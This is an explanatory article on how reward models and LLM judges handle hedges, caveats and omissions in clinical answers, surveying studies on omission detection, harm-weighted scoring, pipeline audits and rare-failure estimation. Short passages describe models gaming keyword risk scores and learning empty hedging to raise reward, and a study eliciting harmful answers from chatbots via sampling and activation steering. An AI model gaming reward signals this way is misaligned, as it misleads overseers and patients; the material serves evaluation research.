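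A similar correction for stated confidence helped one reward model but hurt another. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level each reward model favoured and the answer's correctness. Completely removing the directions associated with stated confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. That model's preference for high confidence had contained some useful information, so developers should tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

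Caveats can also lose reward because they make answers longer. Developers have trained recent reward models not to favour long answers, and some now favour short ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose a short correct maths solution over a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but chose a wordier correct solution only 56.2% of the time. Removing a direction for length raised the second figure to 75.5%. The extra words in this test were padding, so the results don't show how the models treat added warnings.

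### Where the bias against hedges comes from

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of chatbots' overconfidence by examining human preference data, reward models, and language models at several stages of training. They concluded that training on human feedback was a key cause, and found that the people who had compared the answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Reward models learn from comparisons of this kind, so the bias offers a simple explanation for the later results, although the study covers chatbots from 2023.

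This is compatible with EMBER's finding that people ignore hedges, because EMBER's annotators checked answers against a reference, whereas preference annotators choose the answer they like better. A person may accept that a hedged answer is correct and still prefer a more confidently worded one.

The bias may not involve likelihood. A grader that used only the average log-probability might even favour a stock hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", because the phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. Neither EMBER nor Fein and colleagues' hedging test measured how probable the hedged wording was, so likelihood may contribute to the bias, but their results can be explained without it.

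Readers are less likely to check an answer that has no hedge. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of a chatbot's answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements such as "I'm certain". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. If training removes the hedge from a doubtful dose, many readers will lose their reason to check it.

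### A case in which a judge rewarded hedging

Automated judges don't always penalise hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 model answers to questions about images, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three recent judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all gave the changed answers higher average scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Because the test combined hedges with stock phrases, it can't show which raised the scores.

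The training data give more direct evidence. In a large set of answer pairs labelled by LLM judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After DPO training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model, used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common. Longer answers contain more expressions of every kind, so length may account for part of the increase.

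The task may explain the difference from EMBER. A judge looking for false claims about an image has some reason to be lenient with "there appears to be a dog", which claims less than "there is a dog", but that reason doesn't apply when a judge checks a trivia answer against a reference. The newer judges or the milder hedges could also explain the difference, and no study here varied these factors separately.

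More hedging isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model can learn to write "appears to be" about everything it sees. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced the judge with a score based on the model's internal features. They separated features that respond only to text, including hedging, from those that respond to both text and images. The score is the share of an answer's shared features that the image also activates:

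$$\text{grounding} = \frac{|S_{\text{image}} \cap S_{\text{answer}}|}{|S_{\text{answer}}|}$$

Here $S_{\text{image}}$ and $S_{\text{answer}}$ are the sets of shared features that the image and the answer activate. For three models on three benchmarks, training on pairs labelled this way reduced invented details more than training on the judge's labels did. Hedges have little direct effect on the score, so the method removes the reward for empty hedging but also doesn't reward justified doubt.

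### When a hedge deserves a penalty

A hedge is informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it hedges every answer, the hedges don't help the reader decide which answers to check. If it hedges 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones, a hedged answer has a 77% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one has a 9% chance.

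A grader can measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. In the last row, each kind of wording counts as a statement of how often such answers are right.

| How the model words its 100 answers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.30 |
| Always "about 70% sure" | 0.21 |
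| Hedges 31 answers, 24 of them wrong | 0.11 |

Constant hedging scores better than constant certainty because it at least reflects the model's average accuracy, but selective hedging scores much better than either. A grader that penalises every hedge pushes the model towards constant certainty, and one that rewards every hedge pushes it towards constant hedging. Real hedges have been less informative than those in this example. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident answers 53% of the time.

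EMBER can't measure whether a model hedges on the answers it gets wrong, because EMBER added hedges without regard to whether the answer was right. It tested whether judges could assess correctness, so the judges were supposed to ignore the hedges. To grade the hedging, a developer needs many answers from the same model. One practical method is to remove the hedges, grade the answers for correctness, and check whether the incorrect answers were the ones with hedges.

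Caveats about a reader's situation express a condition rather than doubt, so they need a different test: whether they change what some readers should do. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked to list some blue items. GPT-4's answer began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5's was just a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its own answer. Marking the disclaimer down was fair because it gave the user nothing to act on. "Ask a doctor first if you have liver disease" does change what some readers should do, so a program that strips hedges before grading must leave it in.

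## Detecting what an answer leaves out

Omissions appear to be among the most common errors in AI-written clinical text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors in San Diego tried a tool that summarises patient records. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 complaints about missing information and 5 about hallucinations, which are invented or wrong statements. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although a source note did.

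These were comments, not a systematic count of errors, and the tool was old. It ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, which limited how many notes it could summarise. But other evidence is consistent with the comments. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in those audits.

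### Why gaps are hard to spot

Missing text adds no term to a likelihood score, and language models also struggle to find gaps when told to look for them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to program code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its reported lines that were actually missing. A short program that compares the two documents line by line would get nearly everything right.

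Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. Their F1 scores were about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Comparing these scores with those for missing lines is a little unfair because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would have looked out of place, whereas the missing lines were ordinary.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other tokens in its input, because a deleted line leaves no token to draw on. When they put the words "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This supports the explanation, but the marker also showed where the gaps were, which nobody checking a real answer would know.

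The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would have trouble detecting a single missing caveat. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better on these simple deletions.

### How LLM judges handle missing facts

Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes. They couldn't use doctors' own notes as an answer key, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. Instead, they used language models to list the facts in each transcript, check the list and correct the note to match. They then planted one error in each copy of a corrected note, which gave them 500 pairs of a clean note and a flawed one. The flawed note omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

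Eight judges, all using the same GPT model with no reasoning effort to reflect the cost limits of real use, then checked the notes against the transcripts. The researchers instructed some to check only that the transcript supported everything in the note, and others to check also that nothing important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran it either once or eight times per note.

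The table's two discrimination columns show the chance that a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice a judge has only one version, so the last two columns show how often it flagged a note when given that note alone. The results cover 495 of the pairs.

| Judge checks for | Answer | Runs | Discrimination, added or altered facts | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
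|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
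| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

A judge that checks only for support has no basis for penalizing an omission, so its score of 0.500 is unsurprising. More importantly, judges told to check for completeness scored only 0.539 to 0.634. Two of them flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

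Rewording the instructions did little. The company behind the study had a commercial judge whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered the judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556. Running a judge eight times instead of once added 0.036 on average.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. GEPA's rewrite of the best judge's prompt improved discrimination by 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used, which is well within the noise.

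Two other changes had more effect. Letting a GPT judge reason before answering raised its discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes. It also got better at detecting additions, so the gap between the two didn't close. A Gemini judge that checked for completeness flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with omissions in a single call, and only 0.9% to 3.6% of clean notes. No GPT judge in the table came close. The Gemini model's reasoning can't be turned off, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both.

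### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" is a bad question because it gives the judge nothing specific to look for. They replace it with many narrow questions. First, a model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A judge then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note. For example, if a doctor told a patient with liver disease not to start methotrexate, the judge would check whether the note includes that instruction.

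The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent. Flagging notes in which too small a share of the facts is present has the same dilution problem as average log-probability, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the share. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, and a threshold on the share caught 7.6%.

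Most of the improvement seems to come from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list gave 0.786.

In the second version of the repair, the judge lists the transcript's facts, checks each one, and scores the note in a single call. The prompt came from an early GEPA search and worked poorly at first because the judge had no room to work through these steps. With reasoning turned on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any lower score. They ran it three times and took the majority verdict.

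| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 49 of the notes with omissions and 22 of the complete notes, so 69% of its flags would be right. It would miss the other 151 notes with omissions. The single prompt would flag about 74 notes with omissions and 50 complete notes, so 60% of its flags would be right, and it would miss 126 notes with omissions.

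The single prompt finds more at a tenth of the cost, but the reviewer then has to search the transcript for whatever is missing, whereas the pipeline identifies what to look for. The pipeline is weaker at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any true ones, so invented content needs a separate check.

Listing the facts may not be what made the single prompt work. With the same reasoning budget, an ordinary completeness prompt reached a discrimination of 0.670, compared with 0.669 for the prompt from GEPA. The researchers didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would also give clean notes a perfect score.

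### The fact that appears twice

Both versions fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. This repetition also made the benchmark hard to build, because only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks.

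In 55 of 61 cases where the note still contained the fact, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Such a note is arguably complete, so not flagging it could be right, but a doctor who checks the allergy section will miss a penicillin allergy mentioned only in a sentence explaining the choice of antibiotic. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

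### How far to trust the repair

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI and designed the pipeline. A doctor who was also an author compared the pipeline's verdicts with an ordinary judge's, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline in all ten cases. Composo has released the note pairs, prompts and benchmark results, so others can repeat the tests.

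The pipeline also resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, since both begin by listing facts from the transcript, and this could have favoured the pipeline. A simple fact-checking recipe with different prompts achieved similar discrimination, which is some evidence against such a bias, but it had no usable threshold and flagged almost every clean note.

The published rates did not hold for real notes. The researchers applied both methods to 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), the company's companion study of three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed. With a lowered threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm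 rate of 5.2%. A clinic would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes.

### Answers without a source to check against

When a patient asks a chatbot a question, there is no transcript that lists what the answer should contain, so omissions are harder to detect. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on this problem in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a Johns Hopkins University study. They used three models as judges and several kinds of grading instructions. The answers came from MedExpert, in which clinicians had marked omissions in 540 chatbot answers, and from HealthBench, in which clinicians had written a checklist for each question.

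The judges' AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for confidence scores, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Giving the judges worked examples made them flag more answers but raised the AUC by less than 0.02 on average across the twelve comparisons.

Checklists worked well only in a comparison that DeLucia and colleagues exclude. With the clinicians' checklists for HealthBench, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93, but GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to decide which answers counted as complete. On MedExpert, where the models wrote the checklists themselves, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. Breaking the question into separate checks therefore doesn't help much if the checklist has the wrong items. The items for checking a clinical note come from the transcript, but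 writing them for a chatbot's answer requires medical knowledge.

A judge can correctly call an answer incomplete but identify the wrong omission. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their explanations identified the same omission only about a quarter of the time, according to an automated comparison. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. Revising the answer based on the judge's explanation would have added reasonable advice but still left out the warning the clinician considered necessary.

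In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the average number of omissions reported in medical answers varied with both the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them. They recommend using several judges.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

Another way to get the list is to learn it from what clinicians have included before. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, did this for the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. They used records of 5,000 admissions. For each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes, GPT-5-mini judged whether the clinician's own summary reflected the sentence's content. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict those labels, which gives each sentence $s$ in a new patient's record $\mathcal{S}$ a salience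 score:

$$f_{\text{sal}}(s \mid \mathcal{S}) = P(\text{a clinician's summary would reflect } s \mid \mathcal{S})$$

To screen an AI-written summary, the program takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences from the record, uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one, and reports those it leaves out. Only these 100 checks need a large model, so a screening costs $0.03 to $0.13 however long the record is.

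For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten omissions from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They didn't know which system had produced which omissions.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR did better in both respects, but the clinicians often disagreed about what counted as an omission. They also reviewed only sentences that one of the systems had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many omissions both systems missed. A language model's explanation accompanied each sentence and may have influenced the clinicians.

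The score measures what clinicians usually write, which isn't always what a patient needs. Suppose the notes for 1,000 admissions contain a warning about a rare drug interaction, but clinicians repeated it in only 50 summaries. A well-trained model would give the warning a salience of about 0.05. With about 580 sentences in a typical record, the warning would probably not make the top 100, so the program wouldn't check whether the summary included it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not capture everything important. Their review couldn't measure this problem because the clinicians, who had the full notes, judged only the ten highest-ranked omissions from each system.

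Like a likelihood filter, the model can therefore rank rare content low because it is rare. Clinicians may have had good reasons to leave some warnings out, such as a separate medication list that already contained them. But they also forget things, and a model trained on their summaries learns both kinds of omission. A hospital could reduce the risk by always checking sentences about certain topics, such as allergies and dose changes, whatever their score.

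### Comparing likelihoods to find an omission

A single likelihood score can't show that something is missing, but comparing two scores sometimes can. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, developed such a method for machine translation, called contrastive conditioning. It starts with the average log-probability of a translation $Y$ given its source sentence $X$, written $\text{score}(Y \mid X)$. The program then deletes one phrase $e$ from the source and scores the same translation again. It reports $e$ as untranslated if

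$$\text{score}(Y \mid X \setminus e) > \text{score}(Y \mid X)$$

A translation that leaves out a phrase should fit the source without that phrase better than it fits the full source. In the paper's example, a German translation left out "after landing", and its score rose when the program deleted those words from the English.

Suppose a translation of "Take methotrexate once a week unless you have liver disease" leaves out the last clause and ends after "once a week". Given the full source, the full stop there might have a probability of only 0.05, because the model puts most of its probability on continuing. If the clause is removed from the source too, the full stop might have a probability of 0.9. Assume that the translation's other nine tokens have an average log-probability of -0.3 with either source. Assume also that a complete translation has eight more tokens, which average -0.3 with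 the full source and -3.0 with the shortened one.

| Translation | Score, full source | Score, source without the clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the clause | -0.57 | -0.28 | Omission reported |
| Includes the clause | -0.30 | -1.50 | Nothing reported |

The program chooses which phrases to delete by analysing the grammar of the source and picking complete phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, numeral, adverb or interjection. It would test the clause about liver disease and could test a dose. Particles such as "not" aren't on the list, so the method as published would never check whether "not" alone is missing.

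Vamvas and Sennrich compared the errors their method detected with those that professional raters had marked in news translations. Their baseline was a model trained on artificial omissions.

| Omissions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, contrastive conditioning | 22.3% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| English–German, trained baseline | 40.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Chinese–English, contrastive conditioning | 25.8% | 62.0% | 36.5% |
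| Chinese–English, trained baseline | 49.6% | 9.4% | 15.9% |

The method found far more omissions than the baseline but raised more false alarms. Language experts checked the exact words it highlighted and found that 36.3% of the German cases and 13.8% of the Chinese ones were real omissions. That may be good enough to help a translator who will read the text anyway. Unlike the LLM judges, the method was much worse at finding additions than omissions, with F1 scores of 6.3% and 3.4% for additions, though the test data contained few of them.

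Summaries are harder, because a good summary leaves out most of its source. Deleting a source sentence that the summary rightly ignores could raise the score and cause a false alarm. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) avoids this by checking one fact at a time, but someone has to name each fact in advance. It replaces the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and measures how much the summary's average log-probability falls. The log-probability should fall noticeably if the summary states the fact and hardly change if it doesn't.

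The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included the fact and the other left it out. Averaging over up to three replacements gave AUROCs of 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models. The plain likelihood of the summary gave 0.581 to 0.603, and the best method that used only the text, without token probabilities, reached 0.640.

Much of this advantage may come from wording. If a summary copies a phrase from its source, changing that phrase in the source will make the summary less likely, even if the meaning stays the same. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect by rewording the facts without changing their meaning, then subtracted it. With a single replacement per fact, the AUROC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. A summary that states a caveat in its own words could therefore look as if it had left the caveat out.

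The list of facts could come from a transcript, as in the fact-by-fact pipeline, or from a salience model such as OmitEHR. None of these studies has combined such a list with a likelihood comparison. The combination would probably still fail to flag a fact that the note puts under the wrong heading, because the note's likelihood would fall when the fact changed, just as it would if the fact were in the right place.

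## Weighting errors by harm and testing a pipeline

A missing liver warning can do more harm than a missing greeting, but most of the scores described so far weight all words or all facts equally. Developers can instead weight each error by the harm it could cause. They also need to measure what each step of a pipeline removes, because a score for the final answer can't show which step removed a warning.

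### A score for risky phrases

The Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score from *Beyond Accuracy* counts phrases that could lead to harm if a patient acted on them. It adds up the weights of the phrases and divides by a term that grows slowly with the answer's length, $|x|$:

$$\text{RSHS}(x) = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, n(p, x)}{1 + \log(1 + |x|)}$$

Here $w_p$ is the weight of phrase type $p$, and $n(p, x)$ is 1 if the answer contains a phrase of that type and 0 if not. As mentioned earlier, a dose has a weight of 3.0 and a frequency 1.5. "Do not" has a weight of 1.2, "contraindicated" 2.5 and "go to the ER" 3.0. Advice against seeking medical care has the highest weight, 4.0. Naming warfarin, insulin or one of a few other high-risk drugs adds 2.5, but naming methotrexate adds nothing.

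The paper compared three sizes of FLAN-T5, an old family of Google models, on 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31.0% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for the middle-sized one, and urged patients to seek care promptly in 33.5%, compared with 2.0%. The smallest model wrote prohibitions most often, in 27.5% of its answers. The highest scores tended to come from the larger models. None of the three wrote a dose, so the comparison did not test the weight for doses.

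The score isn't calibrated to clinical risk and, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the advice is bad. For example, the methotrexate answer from the first section contains a dose, a frequency, "take" (1.2) and "do not", which add up to 6.9. At 50 tokens, its score is 1.40.

| Change to the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.40 |
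| "15 mg" becomes "150 mg" | 1.40 |
| "Do not take methotrexate every day" loses its "not" | 1.16 |
| Adds "If you develop a fever, go to the emergency room" | 1.9 |

The tenfold overdose makes no difference, the deadly reversal lowers the risk score, and a sensible warning raises it.

Keywords also miss paraphrases. "Fifteen milligrams" doesn't match the pattern for a dose, so a model trained to lower the score could write doses in words, or leave out doses and warnings altogether. A model rewarded for the same phrases could instead increase its reward by telling every patient to go to the emergency room.

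### Weighting mistakes instead of phrases

A better approach is to compare the output with a correct version and attach the weights to the mistakes. Chang and colleagues did this for radio instructions to pilots, with the weights that they had derived from air traffic controllers' ratings. They compared two ways of combining the items in an instruction, where $m_i$ is 1 if the model got item $i$ right and 0 if not:

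$$\text{linear} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{geometric} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 and is included to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In one example, where a model got only the altitude wrong, the linear score was 0.68 and the geometric score was 0.02. When the mistake was naming the wrong control unit, which is less serious, the linear score was 0.92 and the geometric score was 0.39. Across 200 outputs, the geometric score correlated at 0.68 with controllers' ratings, compared with 0.59 for the linear score.

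The exact weights mattered less than this way of combining them. When Chang and colleagues gave every item the same weight, the ranking of the eight models in their main comparison did not change. The size of the penalty depends on $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.001, the wrong altitude would score about 0.11, so the geometric score is more useful for ranking models than for measuring how dangerous an error is.

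They used the same idea in training. Ordinary training minimises the average surprisal of the tokens in the correct answer. Their version gives each token $y_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\bigl(-\log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr)}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Tokens for the most critical items, which here included headings, had the highest weights. The paper gives the weights for a second task, in which the model judged whether a pilot's readback (repetition of an instruction) was safe: 2.0 for the stated risk level, 1.5 for the type of error and 0.5 for the explanation. The most dangerous examples counted double, and correct readbacks counted 0.7 times.

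In the 40-token methotrexate answer, the dose has a surprisal of 1.2 nats and the other 39 tokens average 0.5, so the dose contributes about 6% of the ordinary loss. With a weight of 10, it would contribute 38%.

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to extract the items from instructions. The model found 20.8% of headings after ordinary training and 67.7% after training with the weighted loss. The share of instructions it extracted without mistakes rose from 39.6% to 58.4%. However, the weighted version went through the training data three times and the ordinary version twice, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. The method also needs labels that mark which tokens are critical, and it can't teach the model to give a warning that is missing from the training answers.

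### When a total hides a serious error

Even with weights, a good total can hide a dangerous failure. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 synthetic lung cancer cases for *OpenMTB-Audit*, each with a proposed treatment for a system to assess. In 60 of them, the drug suited the tumour but the recommendation lacked a caveat, such as one about the patient's poor general condition. The correct label for these was "partially supported".

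GPT-4o with a checklist prompt got a safety score of 90.1 out of 100, and a rule-based program by the same researchers got 92.4. Yet GPT-4o labeled none of the 60 cases correctly, while the program labeled 93% of them correctly. GPT-4o labeled 31 of the treatments fully supported and the other 29 unsupported.

The total hid this because catching these overconfident recommendations makes up only 5% of the score, and any label except "supported" counts as a catch. Missing the caveat in 31 of 60 cases lowered GPT-4o's total by about 2.6 points through that part of the score. The 93% probably overstates how well the program works, since the same team designed its rules and the cases. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the same scoring would hide this failure in a newer one.

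One solution is to cap the total score. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a test of simulated mental health patients, gives a conversation with any severe error at most 2 out of 5, however good the rest is. Another is to report serious errors separately. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) add a flag for safety-critical errors alongside their scores, although they haven't yet tested whether different raters would agree on the flag.

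Both solutions depend on the grader detecting the error. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions from 0 to 4 and multiplies the result by up to 4.0 for emergencies, so a serious omission that the grader scores as 0 stays at 0. Its grader labelled 329 responses as covering every critical action, but in 98 of them it had marked at least one action as missed.

### An audit by content class

A developer can find out where a pipeline loses warnings by measuring recall for each content class, which is the share of items in that class that remains after a given step. This requires first defining the classes with people who know the field. For drug advice, the classes might be doses, schedules, contraindications, prohibitions and referrals to a doctor.

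The experts should also rate how serious each kind of loss is, and the developer should check how far they agree. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated harmful advice on a five-level World Health Organization scale, from no harm to death. Two people rated some of the items to measure agreement. Experts may disagree most about caveats. When Chang and colleagues asked controllers about a pilot who drops a condition such as "after passing RIVER", 50% called the risk high and 45% put it in a higher category.

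The next step is to build labelled examples. Each class needs both common and unusual wordings, because likelihood-based methods treat the two differently. The set also needs answers that require no warning, to show when a pipeline gets perfect recall by adding a warning to everything.

The developer then runs the examples through each step separately and counts the items in each class before and after. Suppose a compressor keeps 90% of the dose warnings in the source documents, the model includes 80% of those in its answers, and a ranker keeps 70% of what remains. About 50% of the warnings reach the reader, even though each step keeps at least 70%.

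A low recall means little until the developer compares it with random removal at the same rate. Suppose a filter keeps 500 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of the original answers carry a dose warning:

| Answers | Before | After | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dose warning | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Without one | 960 | 488 | 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Random removal would keep about 20 of the 40 answers with dose warnings, and would keep 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The filter is therefore very probably selecting against these answers. The strength of this effect is less certain, because 12 out of 40 is compatible with a true recall from about 18% to 45%.

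Somebody should then read the 28 lost answers. If their wording is unusual, a separate threshold or a quota might keep them. If most of them state the wrong dose, removing them was right, and the examples need correcting.

The developer should repeat the audit whenever a model, prompt, threshold or tokeniser changes. A provider can replace the model it offers under a given name without notice, so Chang and colleagues recorded the date of every test.

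### How many cases an audit needs

Finding no losses doesn't prove that there are none. If a step loses a share $p$ of the warnings, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. Finding no losses in 40 cases is still consistent with a true loss rate of about 7.5%. To bound the rate at 1%, the developer needs about 300 cases without a loss. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* covers other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the same 1% bound requires about 460 cases without a loss.

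One loss in 300 cases raises the 95% bound to about 1.6%. Each class needs its own 300 cases, so five classes need 1,500. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten warnings don't count as 300 independent cases.

The guide also covers how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects, which matters just as much here. The fact-by-fact pipeline for clinical notes detected about a quarter of the notes with omissions. If a checker with that sensitivity finds no omissions in 300 cases, the true omission rate could still be about 4%.

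### Estimating very rare failures

For some failures, a 1% rate is far too high. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling, a tester would have to check 30,000 answers and find none dangerous.

In their 2026 ICML paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how much a short test can miss. They gave five open chatbots 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

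They then estimated these rare probabilities with fewer samples by a method called importance sampling. It draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and corrects for the alteration. To build the altered model, they compared the chatbot's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference while it was writing. If $P$ is the original model and $Q$ the altered one, the estimate from $k$ answers is

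$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if a judge considers answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 if not.

Imagine a chatbot that omits the liver warning in 1 of 10,000 answers, and an altered version that omits it in half. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 lack the warning. If each of these is 5,000 times likelier under the altered version, it counts as only 1/5,000 of a case:

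$$\frac{250 \times \frac{1}{5000}}{500} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Sampling 500 answers from the original chatbot would find no omission 95% of the time.

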